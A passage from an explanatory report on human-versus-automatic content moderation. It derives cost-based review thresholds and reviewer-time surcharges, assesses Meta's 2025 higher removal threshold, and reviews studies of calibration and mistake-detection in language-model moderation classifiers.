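If reviewers have *C* hours in total, and each type of reserved work *i* brings *nᵢ* cases that take *tᵢ* hours each, then *D* = *C* − Σ*nᵢtᵢ* hours are left. Here *D* is 600 hours, or 36,000 minutes, which is enough for 24,000 jobs of the platform's choosing at 1.5 minutes each. A routing rule based on all 1,000 hours would send reviewers 40,000 of these jobs.

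The platform reserves this time for different reasons. EU law requires staff to be involved in handling complaints, but having people read many of the legal reports may be the platform's own choice, like Meta's promise to keep people on its most serious decisions. Audits use an *audit sample*, a random selection of flagged and unflagged posts. Neither the EU Act nor Ofcom's code prescribes such a sample, although both expect platforms to measure accuracy. If the platform cut the 50 audit hours first in a busy week, it could not tell how many mistakes the rush had caused.

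The reserved hours also depend on how much the platform automates. Suppose the 5,000 appeals come from 250,000 automatic removals, an appeal rate of 2%. The platform then lowers its removal threshold, and the software removes another 50,000 posts. Because these posts are less clear-cut, users appeal 4% of them, which adds 2,000 appeals and 100 hours. Discretionary hours fall from 600 to 500, so automating those 50,000 decisions saves less reviewer time than it first appeared.

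The platform needs a separate budget of reviewer hours for each language and specialism, because the total can hide a shortage. If its Finnish team has 20 hours a day and spends 14 of them on appeals, legal reports and audits, only 30% of its time is left for other cases, compared with 60% across the platform. A single review band for all languages would send the Finnish team more work than it could finish.

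## Setting the boundary between automatic decisions and human review

The platform in the last example had 600 reviewer hours a day left after its required work, enough for 24,000 jobs of its own choosing. It can pick them by comparing the likely downsides of each possible decision on a post.

For hate speech, a platform needs two thresholds, with people deciding the posts that score between them. Using one threshold, removing every post above it and leaving up the rest, would be simpler but works badly. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages they studied. Even among the 0.5% of tweets that the classifiers scored as most hateful, 38% were offensive but not hateful.

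### The cheapest of three actions

Let *p* be the estimated chance that a post breaks a rule. The calculation assumes that *p* is calibrated, so that about 30% of posts scored 0.3 are violations. A platform has to test this separately. Leaving a post up is a mistake only if it breaks a rule, so the expected loss is *p* times the loss from a missed violation. Removing it is a mistake only if it breaks no rule, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false removal. The loss from a review is the reviewer's time. The calculation also assumes, for now, that reviewers are always right.

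Suppose that a miss costs $10, a false removal $5 and a review $0.50. These prices are invented, but the review price is realistic because $0.50 pays for 90 seconds of a reviewer's time at the $20 hourly wage that Tonneau and colleagues assume.

| Chance of a violation | Leave up | Remove | Review | Cheapest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.02 | $0.20 | $4.90 | $0.50 | Leave up |
| 0.33 | $3.33 | $3.33 | $0.50 | Review |
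| 0.50 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 | Review |
| 0.95 | $9.50 | $0.25 | $0.50 | Remove |

Leaving a post up costs the same as reviewing it when 10*p* = 0.50, so the lower threshold is 0.05. Removing it costs the same as reviewing it when 5(1 − *p*) = 0.50, so the upper threshold is 0.90. In general, if a review costs *r*, a miss *M* and a false removal *F*, the review band runs from *r*/*M* to 1 − *r*/*F*. The car-park video's score of 0.62 is well inside the band. If that score were calibrated, leaving the video up would cost $6.20 on average and removing it would cost $1.90.

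A review saves the most at *p* = 1/3, not at 0.5. Without a reviewer, the platform would take the cheaper of the two automatic actions, so a review avoids the expected cost of that action. At 1/3, both actions have an expected cost of $3.33, and a review saves a net $2.83. At 0.5, the platform would remove the post at an expected cost of $2.50, so a review saves only $2.00. The saving is always largest at *p* = *F*/(*M* + *F*), which equals 0.5 only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

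The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), in which a pattern recognition system declines to answer when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule for two classes and equally bad errors as a pair of probability thresholds, *c* and 1 − *c*, where *c* is the loss from declining as a fraction of the loss from an error. With *c* = 0.2, the system declines when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. The decision is the same whether a probability above 0.8 is really 0.88 or 0.96, so a platform needs accurate probabilities mainly around its two thresholds.

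### Allowing for reviewers' mistakes

If reviewers err in 10% of cases, whether or not the post is a violation, the expected cost of a review is 0.50 + 0.1 × [10*p* + 5(1 − *p*)] = 1.00 + 0.50*p* dollars. Setting this equal to the expected cost of each automatic action shows that review is the cheapest option when *p* is between about 0.105 and 0.727.

The review band shrinks much more at the top than at the bottom. Most posts that score 0.85 are violations, so a reviewer's mistakes there are mostly missed violations, which cost $10 each. Automatic removal at that score would be wrong 15% of the time, but each mistake would cost only $5.

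If reviewers err in more than 42.5% of cases, a review isn't worth its cost at any score. Contested posts can easily exceed that error rate. A single reviewer errs 45% of the time on the 55-to-45 posts described earlier, so at these prices the platform would do better to decide them automatically.

### A surcharge for scarce time

If reviewing one post leaves another unreviewed, the review costs more than the reviewer's wages. The platform can account for this by adding a surcharge to the cost of every review and raising it until the number of posts in the band falls to what the available staff can review. The daily volumes in this table are invented, and reviewers are again assumed to be always right.

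| Surcharge | Effective cost of a review | Review band | Jobs a day |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| None | $0.50 | 0.05 to 0.90 | 60,000 |
| $0.50 | $1.00 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 36,000 |
| $1.00 | $1.50 | 0.15 to 0.70 | 24,000 |

A surcharge of $1.00 narrows the band to the 24,000 posts the platform can review, dropping those where a review gained least. If the platform had kept the wide band and reviewed the first 24,000 posts to arrive, it would have spent some of its time on posts at 0.06, where a review saves ten cents, while leaving posts at 0.33 unreviewed.

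Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, formally derive the surcharge for a language model that can pass questions to experts. Their "marginal cost of deferral" is the cost of the expert's time plus the expected increase in future costs from lengthening the queue. The best policy is to send a question to an expert whenever the expected cost of the model's error exceeds this marginal cost. If an error costs $10 and the marginal cost is $1.50, the model should answer alone only when it is at least 85% likely to be right, which matches the lower threshold of 0.15 in the table. Because the marginal cost depends on the length of the queue, the ideal threshold does too, and a fixed surcharge is suitable only when the queue is about average. The researchers tested their method on mathematical and medical questions, and they assume that experts never err.

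The platform can also use the surcharge to judge whether it has enough reviewers. At $1.00, one more review at the edge of the band would cost $0.50 in wages and prevent $1.50 worth of mistakes. If the platform trusts the prices it has put on mistakes, it should hire until the surcharge is close to zero. Tonneau and colleagues' simulation of Twitter in 2022 suggests that real shortages can be large. With the reported number of moderators, review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, so the shortage was at least partly a budget decision.

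### Why one band does not suit every post

A missed death threat costs more than a missed insult. If a miss costs $100 instead of $10, the lower threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.005, so reviewers see posts with as little as a 1 in 200 chance of being violations. With the $1.00 surcharge, it drops from 0.15 to 0.015. The upper threshold doesn't change, because the cost of a false removal is the same.

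In Tonneau and colleagues' data, about 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and roughly half of those were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A reviewer checking that 3.2% would therefore find hate in about 4.5% of the tweets. If a review costs 50 cents, it saves less than it costs on average when a miss is priced at $10 (45 cents), but far more when a miss is priced at $100 ($4.50).

When reviewers are fallible, severe harms can lower the threshold for automatic removal too far. With a miss cost of $100 and a 10% reviewer error rate, this upper threshold falls to about 0.28, because each violation that a reviewer wrongly clears is so expensive. The platform would then automatically remove posts that more likely than not break no rules. Few people would accept that as a permanent decision. Hiding such a post for an hour while two people check it is easier to defend, but the three-action rule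 doesn't include that option.

Review time also varies, so the surcharge should apply per minute rather than per review. An effective cost of $1.50 for 90 seconds is $1.00 a minute. At the original error prices, the review band runs from 0.05 to 0.90 for a comment that takes 30 seconds and from 0.30 to 0.40 for a video that takes three minutes. Anything that takes longer than three minutes and 20 seconds to review has no band, unless mistakes on it cost more than mistakes on a comment.

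Each language team needs its own surcharge, and an overstretched team, such as the Finnish one described earlier, will probably need a narrower band. Classifier quality also matters. In Tonneau and colleagues' simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hate in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable result. Errors in the probabilities are another reason to set thresholds separately. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes different thresholds for different classes.

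Finally, Lykouris and Weng criticise the common practice of setting fixed thresholds on a post's average harmfulness, because it ignores the spread of outcomes that the gun-slang example illustrated. We can use the cost rule to calculate the loss. Suppose that every post of one kind is worth 10 cents to its readers. Of another kind, 90 posts in 100 are worth $1 each and the other ten do $8 of harm each, which also averages out to a benefit of 10 cents. A classifier that estimates only the average can't tell the two kinds apart, so the system would leave both up. Reviewing the first kind changes nothing, but reviewing the second prevents an average of 80 cents of harm per post, so the platform has to estimate the spread as well.

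### Meta's higher threshold

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus its automated filters on illegal and severe violations, act on milder ones only after a user reported them, and require much more confidence before taking anything down. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the trade-off was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

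Under the cost rule, requiring more confidence for automatic removal means assigning a higher cost to false removals. With a $0.50 review, raising the upper threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 implies that a false removal costs $10 instead of $5. If reviewers decide the posts that score between 0.90 and 0.95, the platform pays for the reviews and catches most of the violations. If the platform leaves all of these posts up, it tolerates at least nine violations for each innocent post it spares, because at least 90 of every 100 are violations.

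Meta did some of both, requiring several layers of review before some removals and leaving milder violations up until somebody reported them. Its filters also seem to have been less accurate than those in the example. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. The error rate is normally highest just above a threshold, so Meta may have spared many more innocent posts per violation than the example suggests.

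Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75%. These figures are weak evidence of better accuracy, because a company that removes fewer posts makes fewer wrong removals even if it gets no better at telling violating posts from acceptable ones. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and action on bullying fell from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million. Meta had also loosened its hate speech rules, which would reduce removals at any threshold.

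Precision is a better test, because removing fewer posts at random would leave it unchanged. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. The December 2024 estimate implies 80% to 90%. If the estimates cover similar removals, they suggest a real but possibly modest improvement.

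There are signs of the downside Zuckerberg predicted. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%. Meta called the increase small, although the rate rose by roughly 30% to 50%, and attributed it partly to the work on reducing mistakes. The prevalence of bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. By the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent content had reached 0.20–0.21%, but Meta had by then changed how it trains the reviewers who label its samples, and it attributes the latest rise to real-world events. Most of the increase since 2024 therefore can't be attributed to the thresholds.

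Outside critics found much larger effects. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, compared nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* adds that abusive comments tripled and threats of violence quadrupled, based on language model labels that were about 79% accurate. But these figures are counts, not shares of all comments, and politics also changed in those months. ADL, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, found that total comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress rose eightfold from 4 February 2025. If the 100 pages saw anything similar, abuse could have tripled while becoming a smaller share of the comments. The politicians still received three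 times as much abuse, but the counts don't show how much of the increase the filters would have stopped.

GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, and two partner organisations surveyed more than 7,000 users in 86 countries, and 72% said they saw more hate against protected groups, according to The Advocate. The organisers recruited respondents by email and social media, so people who were already worried were probably more likely to answer. Outside groups were divided over the change. EFF (2025), a digital-rights organisation, welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had caused many mistakes, some of which had reportedly suppressed LGBTQ posts.

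On this evidence, the change worked in the direction Zuckerberg described, but nobody outside Meta can say how many violations it left up for each innocent post it spared. Meta could estimate this ratio by having people label a random sample of posts that scored between the old and new thresholds. The ratio would probably differ by country. The Oversight Board criticised Meta in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* for announcing the changes hastily, and asked it to assess whether less automated detection would do more damage in places with armed conflicts or other crises.

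### Whether speech and harm can have prices

The weakest premise of the cost rule is that someone can put a number on the harm of missing a threat or wrongly removing a joke. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note the general difficulty of setting a cost for declining to answer when the cost of errors is measured in different units.

The platform can express these prices in reviewer time instead of dollars, because the thresholds depend only on the ratios between them. Multiplying every price by ten, for example, would leave the thresholds unchanged. If a review takes 90 seconds, the prices above imply that the platform would use up to 30 minutes of a reviewer's time to prevent one miss and up to 15 minutes to prevent one false removal. A policy team can debate these limits more easily than dollar amounts.

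Any pair of thresholds implies relative weights for misses, false removals and reviews, even if the platform refuses to state them. The platform at the start of this report uses thresholds of 0.20 for leaving posts up and 0.95 for removing them. With calibrated scores and perfect reviewers, those thresholds make sense only if preventing a miss is worth five reviews and preventing a false removal is worth 20. The platform is therefore treating a false removal as four times as bad as a miss, possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

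The prices don't have to be exact either, but a tenfold error can be expensive. If a miss really costs $5 and the platform assumes $10, it reviews some posts scored between 0.05 and 0.10 that it should have left up, and wastes at most 25 cents on each. If a miss really costs $100, the platform loses $4 on average by leaving up a post scored 0.04, when a review would have cost 50 cents.

A more serious problem is that the same words can do more harm at some times than at others. The Oversight Board ordered Meta to take down three posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims during the UK riots of summer 2024, because they risked inciting further unrest within days. It also found that Meta had been too slow to activate its crisis measures. An estimate of the posts' harm based on an ordinary week would have been far too low. People also disagree about how harmful a post is, even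 after long study. Board members split over two posts about immigration that appeared before the 2024 European elections, and the majority found that the posts added to the risk of violence and discrimination.

Some people would object to adding up benefits and harms across users at all. In a case about South Africa's apartheid-era flag, most of the Oversight Board wanted the posts to stay up because removal was not the least intrusive way to address the harm. That kind of test is about what a restriction does to one speaker, whereas the cost rule allows small benefits to many users to outweigh a serious wrong to one. The cost rule is therefore better suited to deciding who gets a review than to deciding what people may say.

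### Error limits instead of prices

A platform that doesn't want to weigh errors against reviewers' time can instead limit the error rate for each policy. It might require that no more than 3% of automatic removals for nudity are wrong, and that no more than one in 1,000 posts it leaves up automatically contains a threat. It then automates as many decisions as the limits allow and sends the rest to people. Alternatively, it can fix the share of cases that software must decide and make as few errors as possible on those. In practice, a platform with a fixed number of reviewers has to do this. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) lists both approaches alongside Chow's.

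Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule. The system ranks cases by the expected cost of deciding them automatically, which can simply be the chance of an error, and sends those above a cutoff to human reviewers. The three differ only in how they find the cutoff, so a platform can switch from prices to limits without rebuilding its software.

Error limits are easier to audit than dollar values for mistakes, because an outsider can check a 3% error rate against a random sample but can't check whether $5 is the right value for a false removal. However, a limit on the average error rate can still allow automatic decisions with a high risk of error. Suppose that a platform allows errors in 2% of its automatic decisions. It has 90,000 posts with a 1% risk of error, 10,000 with a 5% risk and another 10,000 with a 10% risk. It can automate decisions on all the posts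 in the first two groups and 7,500 in the third, for an average of 2%. Each of those 7,500 posts then has a one in ten chance of a wrong decision that no person has reviewed. A platform can prevent this by also capping the risk on any single post, but its reviewers will have more posts to check.

Limits can also require more reviewers than the platform has. If its policies together require 40,000 reviews a day and its reviewers can do 24,000, the platform has to hire people or relax a limit. To choose which limit to relax, it must decide how many wrongly removed jokes are as bad as one missed threat.

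## Testing whether confidence scores find the mistakes

The cost rule works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, and sending doubtful posts to human reviewers helps only if those posts include the classifier's mistakes. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct decisions. *Error ranking* is how well confidence scores place likely mistakes below correct decisions. A platform has to test the two separately because a score can do well on one and badly on the other.

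### Ten posts and two confidence scores

Suppose a classifier makes decisions on ten posts and gets seven right. The platform can compute the classifier's confidence in these decisions in two ways, score A and score B. All the figures are invented.

| Posts | Correct decisions | Score A | Score B | Score B, rescaled |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 5 | 4 of 5 | 70% | 99% | 80% |
| 6 to 10 | 3 of 5 | 70% | 79% | 60% |

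Score A is perfectly calibrated, because it is 70% for every decision and 70% of the decisions are correct. But it doesn't help the platform choose which posts to review. Reviewers with time for five posts would have to pick them at random, and would miss 1.5 of the three mistakes on average. Score B is 19 points too high in both groups, but it is more useful for choosing posts, because reviewers who check posts 6 to 10 miss only one mistake.

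The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts decisions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct decisions, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of decisions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The result is 0 for score A and 0.19 for score B. To measure error ranking, the tester can calculate how often a randomly chosen mistake has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct decision, counting ties as half. Score A gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and score B gets 0.62.

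*Temperature scaling* is a standard way to correct calibration. It converts each confidence *c* to log-odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), divides by a constant *T* and converts the result back. With *T* = 3.3, a confidence of 99% becomes 80%, because its log-odds fall from 4.60 to 1.39. A confidence of 79% becomes 60%, as its log-odds fall from 1.32 to 0.40. The confidence of both groups now matches their actual accuracy. In practice, developers choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled posts.

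Dividing all the log-odds values by the same positive number can't change their order, so posts 6 to 10 still rank below the others, and reviewers who check five posts still miss one mistake.

Scaling can change how many posts go to review, though. Suppose the platform automates every decision with at least 95% confidence. With the original score B, it automates five decisions and gets one wrong, so its error rate is 20% rather than the expected 5% or less. After scaling, no decision reaches 95%, so a person reviews all ten.

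### The Safety-Flag test

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both properties on the same items. The benchmark combines seven public test sets into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, ranging from hateful statements about groups to requests meant to trick a chatbot. Hu tested six general-purpose language models that anyone can download and four guards, which are models trained specifically to detect unsafe text. Each model had to flag each item or leave it alone. The main confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

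All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Their best values of *T* ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's error fell from 0.198 to 0.035.

However, an average calibration error can hide a large error on one type of item. Before scaling, Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged 85% of the harmless items. A platform that removes posts automatically needs to know the error on harmless items.

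To test error ranking, Hu assumed that people would correct the items with the lowest confidence and measured the error rate on the rest. The last column of this table is calculated from Hu's error rates. Choosing items at random would put 50% of the mistakes in the reviewed half.

| Model | Error rate with no review | After reviewing 20% | After reviewing half | Mistakes in the reviewed half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
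| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.433 | 0.332 | 64% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.247 | 62% |

Reviewing half the items cut Gemma's error rate on the rest by about half, but OLMo still got almost a quarter of the remaining items wrong. Yet OLMo was better calibrated than Gemma before scaling, with a calibration error of 0.127 against 0.168. Choosing between them on calibration alone would therefore have led a platform to pick the model whose mistakes are harder to find.

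These results show that a model can have one of the two properties without the other, but they are weak evidence of how well confidence would work on a large platform. No such platform can review half its posts, and even with 20% reviewed, people would have seen only 42% of Gemma's mistakes. Half the test items were harmful, whereas violations are rare in real traffic. The items were all in English, and the models were small and mostly old. Hu ran one newer commercial model, gpt-5.4-mini, but its provider doesn't reveal answer probabilities, so a platform that rents such a model may lack the most useful signal.

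Calibration can also fail when the input changes. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine older guards on 12 datasets and found they tended to be overconfident. One of them, WildGuard, scored 92.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall for requests disguised to get past safety filters, but its calibration error on those requests was 0.349. Changing the instructions can also shift the errors. In four of 12 tests, the balance between false alarms and misses reversed when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". A platform should therefore repeat both tests whenever it changes the model or the prompt, and whenever users change how they write.

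### Training a second model to predict mistakes

A platform can also combine several signals. Bachar and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong.

The language model first processes a post and the definition of a category, such as hate, and outputs a single digit: 0 if the post doesn't fit the category, 1 if it does, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the definition doesn't settle the case. Single digits make it easy to see how the model divides its probability among the possible answers.

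The system then collects three kinds of signal. The first is the pattern of probabilities, such as the top answer's lead over the runner-up. The second is the confidence the model states when asked, both as a number from 0 to 100 and as a band from "very low" to "very high". The third is whether the model used code 2 or 3. These codes also help route cases, since senior reviewers can take those with missing evidence while the policy team looks at unclear rules.

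The second model is a ridge regression, which takes a weighted sum of the signals and penalizes large weights to keep overlapping signals from distorting the result. Bachar and colleagues trained it on posts with known answers and converted its output into a probability that the language model was right. If that probability falls below a threshold, the post goes to a person.

The researchers tested the method on two datasets. The first has 1,680 English texts, each labelled for several categories, which gave about 900 test decisions. The second has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering violence and conflict, drugs and alcohol, and children's content, and gave about 300 test decisions. To make the language models comparable, they fixed the number of mistakes at 150 in each text test and 45 in each video test.

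On text, the second model ranked mistakes better than any single signal for all seven language models tested, but the size of the gain varied a lot. On the ranking measure where 0.5 is guessing, the score for gpt-4o-mini rose from 0.84 to 0.93, but the score for gpt-4o stayed at about 0.91 because its answer probabilities already ranked its mistakes well.

On video, the second model beat the best single signal for three of nine language models and did worse for the other six, although some of the differences were tiny. The largest drop was for gemini-2.5-flash-lite, from 0.75 to 0.68. The smaller training set, about 800 decisions compared with 3,500 for text, may partly explain the six worse results. With only 45 mistakes in each test, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

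Bachar and colleagues also found that having the language model reason step by step before answering inflated its confidence and harmed calibration, so they left it out of their reported results. In other tests, reasoning improved calibration. In Hu's benchmark, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had a calibration error of 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the original. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that step-by-step prompting reduced the error from 0.30 to 0.22 on graduate-level science questions. The effect seems to depend on the model and the task, so a platform should measure it before relying on a reasoning model's confidence.

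### Recalculating the savings

For gpt-4o-mini on text, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 with the second model, compared with $132 for the best single signal and $127 for trusting the language model every time. The formula they print appears to count part of the saving twice. If *M* is the cost of a missed mistake and *R* is the cost of a review, it reads:

Cost = *M* × missed mistakes + (*R* − *M*) × caught mistakes + *R* × unnecessary reviews

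A plain total would add *M* for each missed mistake and *R* for each review. Catching a mistake already lowers that total by *M*, because the mistake no longer counts as missed, but the printed formula subtracts *M* again. Bachar and colleagues describe the result as a cost relative to always trusting the model. But a relative cost would leave out the first term, because missed mistakes cost the same when the model is always trusted.

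The plain totals below are a recalculation from the published figures. Always trusting the model costs $127 for 150 mistakes, so *M* is 127/150, or $0.847. Bachar and colleagues set *R* at about 0.64 of *M*, or $0.542. If the second model catches *k* mistakes in its 148 reviews, the printed formula gives:

0.847 × (150 − *k*) − 0.847*k* + 0.542 × 148 = 207.2 − 1.693*k*

This equals the reported $38 when *k* is about 100. The same calculation for the best single signal, with 331 reviews and a reported cost of $132, gives a *k* of about 103.

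| | Second model | Best single signal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviews | 148 | 331 |
| Mistakes caught | 100 | 103 |
| Mistakes missed | 50 | 47 |
| Cost of reviews | $80.20 | $179.40 |
| Cost of missed mistakes | $42.30 | $39.80 |
| Plain total | about $123 | about $219 |
| Reported cost | $38 | $132 |

A check that doesn't use the reported costs gives similar totals. The accuracy scores Bachar and colleagues print for the same test imply that the second model caught 105 mistakes and the single signal 117, for totals of about $118 and $207. Their table of costs at different review prices also has a problem. With the threshold fixed, the cost should rise as reviews get more expensive, but the printed values for gpt-4o-mini fall from 78 to 38 and then rise to 178.

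On the recalculated figures, the second model is still much better than the single signal because it catches nearly as many mistakes with fewer than half the reviews. But it saves only 3% to 7% compared with having no reviewers, rather than the 70% saving based on the reported costs. Using the single signal costs more than having no reviewers.

The saving is small because reviews are expensive relative to mistakes in this study. When a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, it pays for itself only if the decision has at least a 64% chance of being wrong. About 68% of the second model's reviews found a mistake, which is only slightly above the break-even point. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a mistake on the business lost when customers leave, which may be much less than the harm to users. If a mistake cost $5 and a review $0.50, as in some of the earlier examples, always trusting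 the model would cost $750, using the single signal about $400 and using the second model $324. Whether the method is worth using depends heavily on what the platform thinks a mistake costs.

### Repeated answers and second opinions

If a platform can't see a model's answer probabilities, it can ask the same question several times and count how often the answer changes. In Hu's test, agreement among five answers was worse at ranking mistakes than the probability of a single answer for all six models. Five answers are a coarse measure, because a model that gives an answer with 90% probability will repeat it five times in a row 59% of the time, and then it looks just as certain as a model at 99.9%.

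Asking a model the same question repeatedly also did little to identify posts that people disagree about. In Wawer and Chudziak's test, agreement among ten repeated answers scored 0.64 at predicting which posts had split human annotators, only slightly better than the model's stated confidence. Five copies of the model with different prompts did better, but this advantage disappeared when all five had the same instructions.

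A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Ding analysed 265,000 answers from models in the GPT-4.1 family to difficult science and mathematics exam questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Repeating the question didn't expose these mistakes, though the error rate would probably be lower for most moderation decisions because the exam questions were so hard.

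Asking a second model should help more if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring the probability that a second model gives to the first model's answer, where a low probability suggests an error. The method is meant to catch the first model's confident errors, and it needs no labelled examples.

Comparing a model's answers with those of a near-copy detects mistakes barely better than using the model's own uncertainty. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared a small model with a compressed version of itself. Disagreement between them scored 0.684 at detecting mistakes, 0.001 more than the original model's uncertainty. Asking the original model again with the answer options reordered worked better.

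Even models from different companies share some mistakes. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 46 science questions. Both were wrong on 15, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as expected by chance. So there is good reason to look at a case when a second model disagrees with the decision, but its agreement is weaker evidence that the decision is right.

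### Tests on newer models

Research from 2026 suggests that models' stated confidence has become more informative, but how informative it is varies greatly between models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer commercial models' judgements were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of older models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. On its multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and two models scored better than the human tester.

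The share of mistakes caught by reviewing low-confidence answers can differ between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested flagship models from six companies on 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, asking each question three times. In the version with many irrelevant files, GPT-5.6-sol made 26 mistakes, 22 of them with a stated confidence of 90 or more. Reviewing every answer below 90 would have taken five reviews and caught four mistakes. Claude Fable 5 made 23 mistakes with a stated confidence, and the same rule would have taken 37 reviews and caught 14.

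Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80. A later review found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers. Under provisional corrected grading, the share fell to about 50%, which still leaves many confident mistakes. The models were reading financial documents, which is quite different from judging posts.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) reports the most relevant test for moderation. It includes 14 recent models with calibration errors from 0.05 to 0.19, but they were tested on only 56 comments, too few to rank them reliably. The main experiment used 142,658 comments and one cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. This model was severely overconfident. When it gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, on average only 49% of human raters considered the comment toxic.

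Its confidence also failed to identify contested comments, scoring 0.46 where guessing scores 0.5. Yadav got a better signal by asking six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and measuring how uncertain the answers were. This scored 0.75, but only 0.52 on a hate speech dataset from another platform, so the questions have to match what people disagree about.

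The signal that better identified contested comments was no better than random order at reducing the cost of mistakes. Sending a comment to a reviewer may do little to reduce that cost when people are evenly divided about the comment. The model's own confidence worked well, and so did ranking comments by the expected cost of the lower-cost automatic action, as the cost rule does. A platform that wants to prevent high-cost mistakes and also review contested posts carefully therefore needs two signals, and has to decide how much reviewer time each gets.

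### Why confident mistakes get through

Suppose users start calling a group of immigrants "raccoons", and someone posts "time to get the raccoons out of our street". A model with no examples of this code in its training data gives the post a 1% chance of being a violation. If the model is run ten times, it approves the post every time. A second model trained on similar text approves it too. A model trained to predict mistakes receives the same signals for this post as for thousands of posts about actual raccoons, so it has no basis for sending this one to a person.

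Better statistics can't solve this problem, because any method that ranks posts by a set of signals must give the same rank to two posts with identical signals. Suppose 10,000 posts have the same safe-looking signals, and 100 of them are violations. The best possible predictor would give each post a 1% risk, which would be perfectly calibrated. Reviewing 200 of these posts would find two violations on average, while reviewing 200 posts with a 30% risk would find 60. A platform that follows the scores will always review the second group, so all 100 violations will stay up.

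Confident mistakes can also multiply. When people trying to evade moderation find wording that gets through, others can copy it. If that wording spreads, violations could rise from 1% to 5% of the apparently safe posts while the models' scores stay the same.

To find these posts, the platform needs information that the models don't have. It might come from a user's report, a reviewer who knows the slang, or a random check of decisions that looked safe.

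## Choosing which case a reviewer sees next

A user's report or a random check can bring into the review queue a post that the automated system confidently misjudged, but the mistake stands until a reviewer opens the post. By then the post may have had most of its views. If reviewers can't get through the whole queue, its order also determines which posts they never see.

Small communities can leave the choice to their moderators. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit moderators, found that some worked straight through the queue. Others put reports from people ahead of flags from software. Several did the opposite, starting with posts a filter had caught so they could quickly restore any removed by mistake. A large platform needs a formula because it makes this choice so often. At the end of 2021, about 15,000 reviewers were handling more than two million items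 a day for Meta.

### Meta's three factors

Facebook replaced order of arrival in its queue with three factors: severity, virality and likelihood of violation. Meta defines severity as how likely a post is to lead to harm, online or offline, and virality as how quickly people are sharing it.

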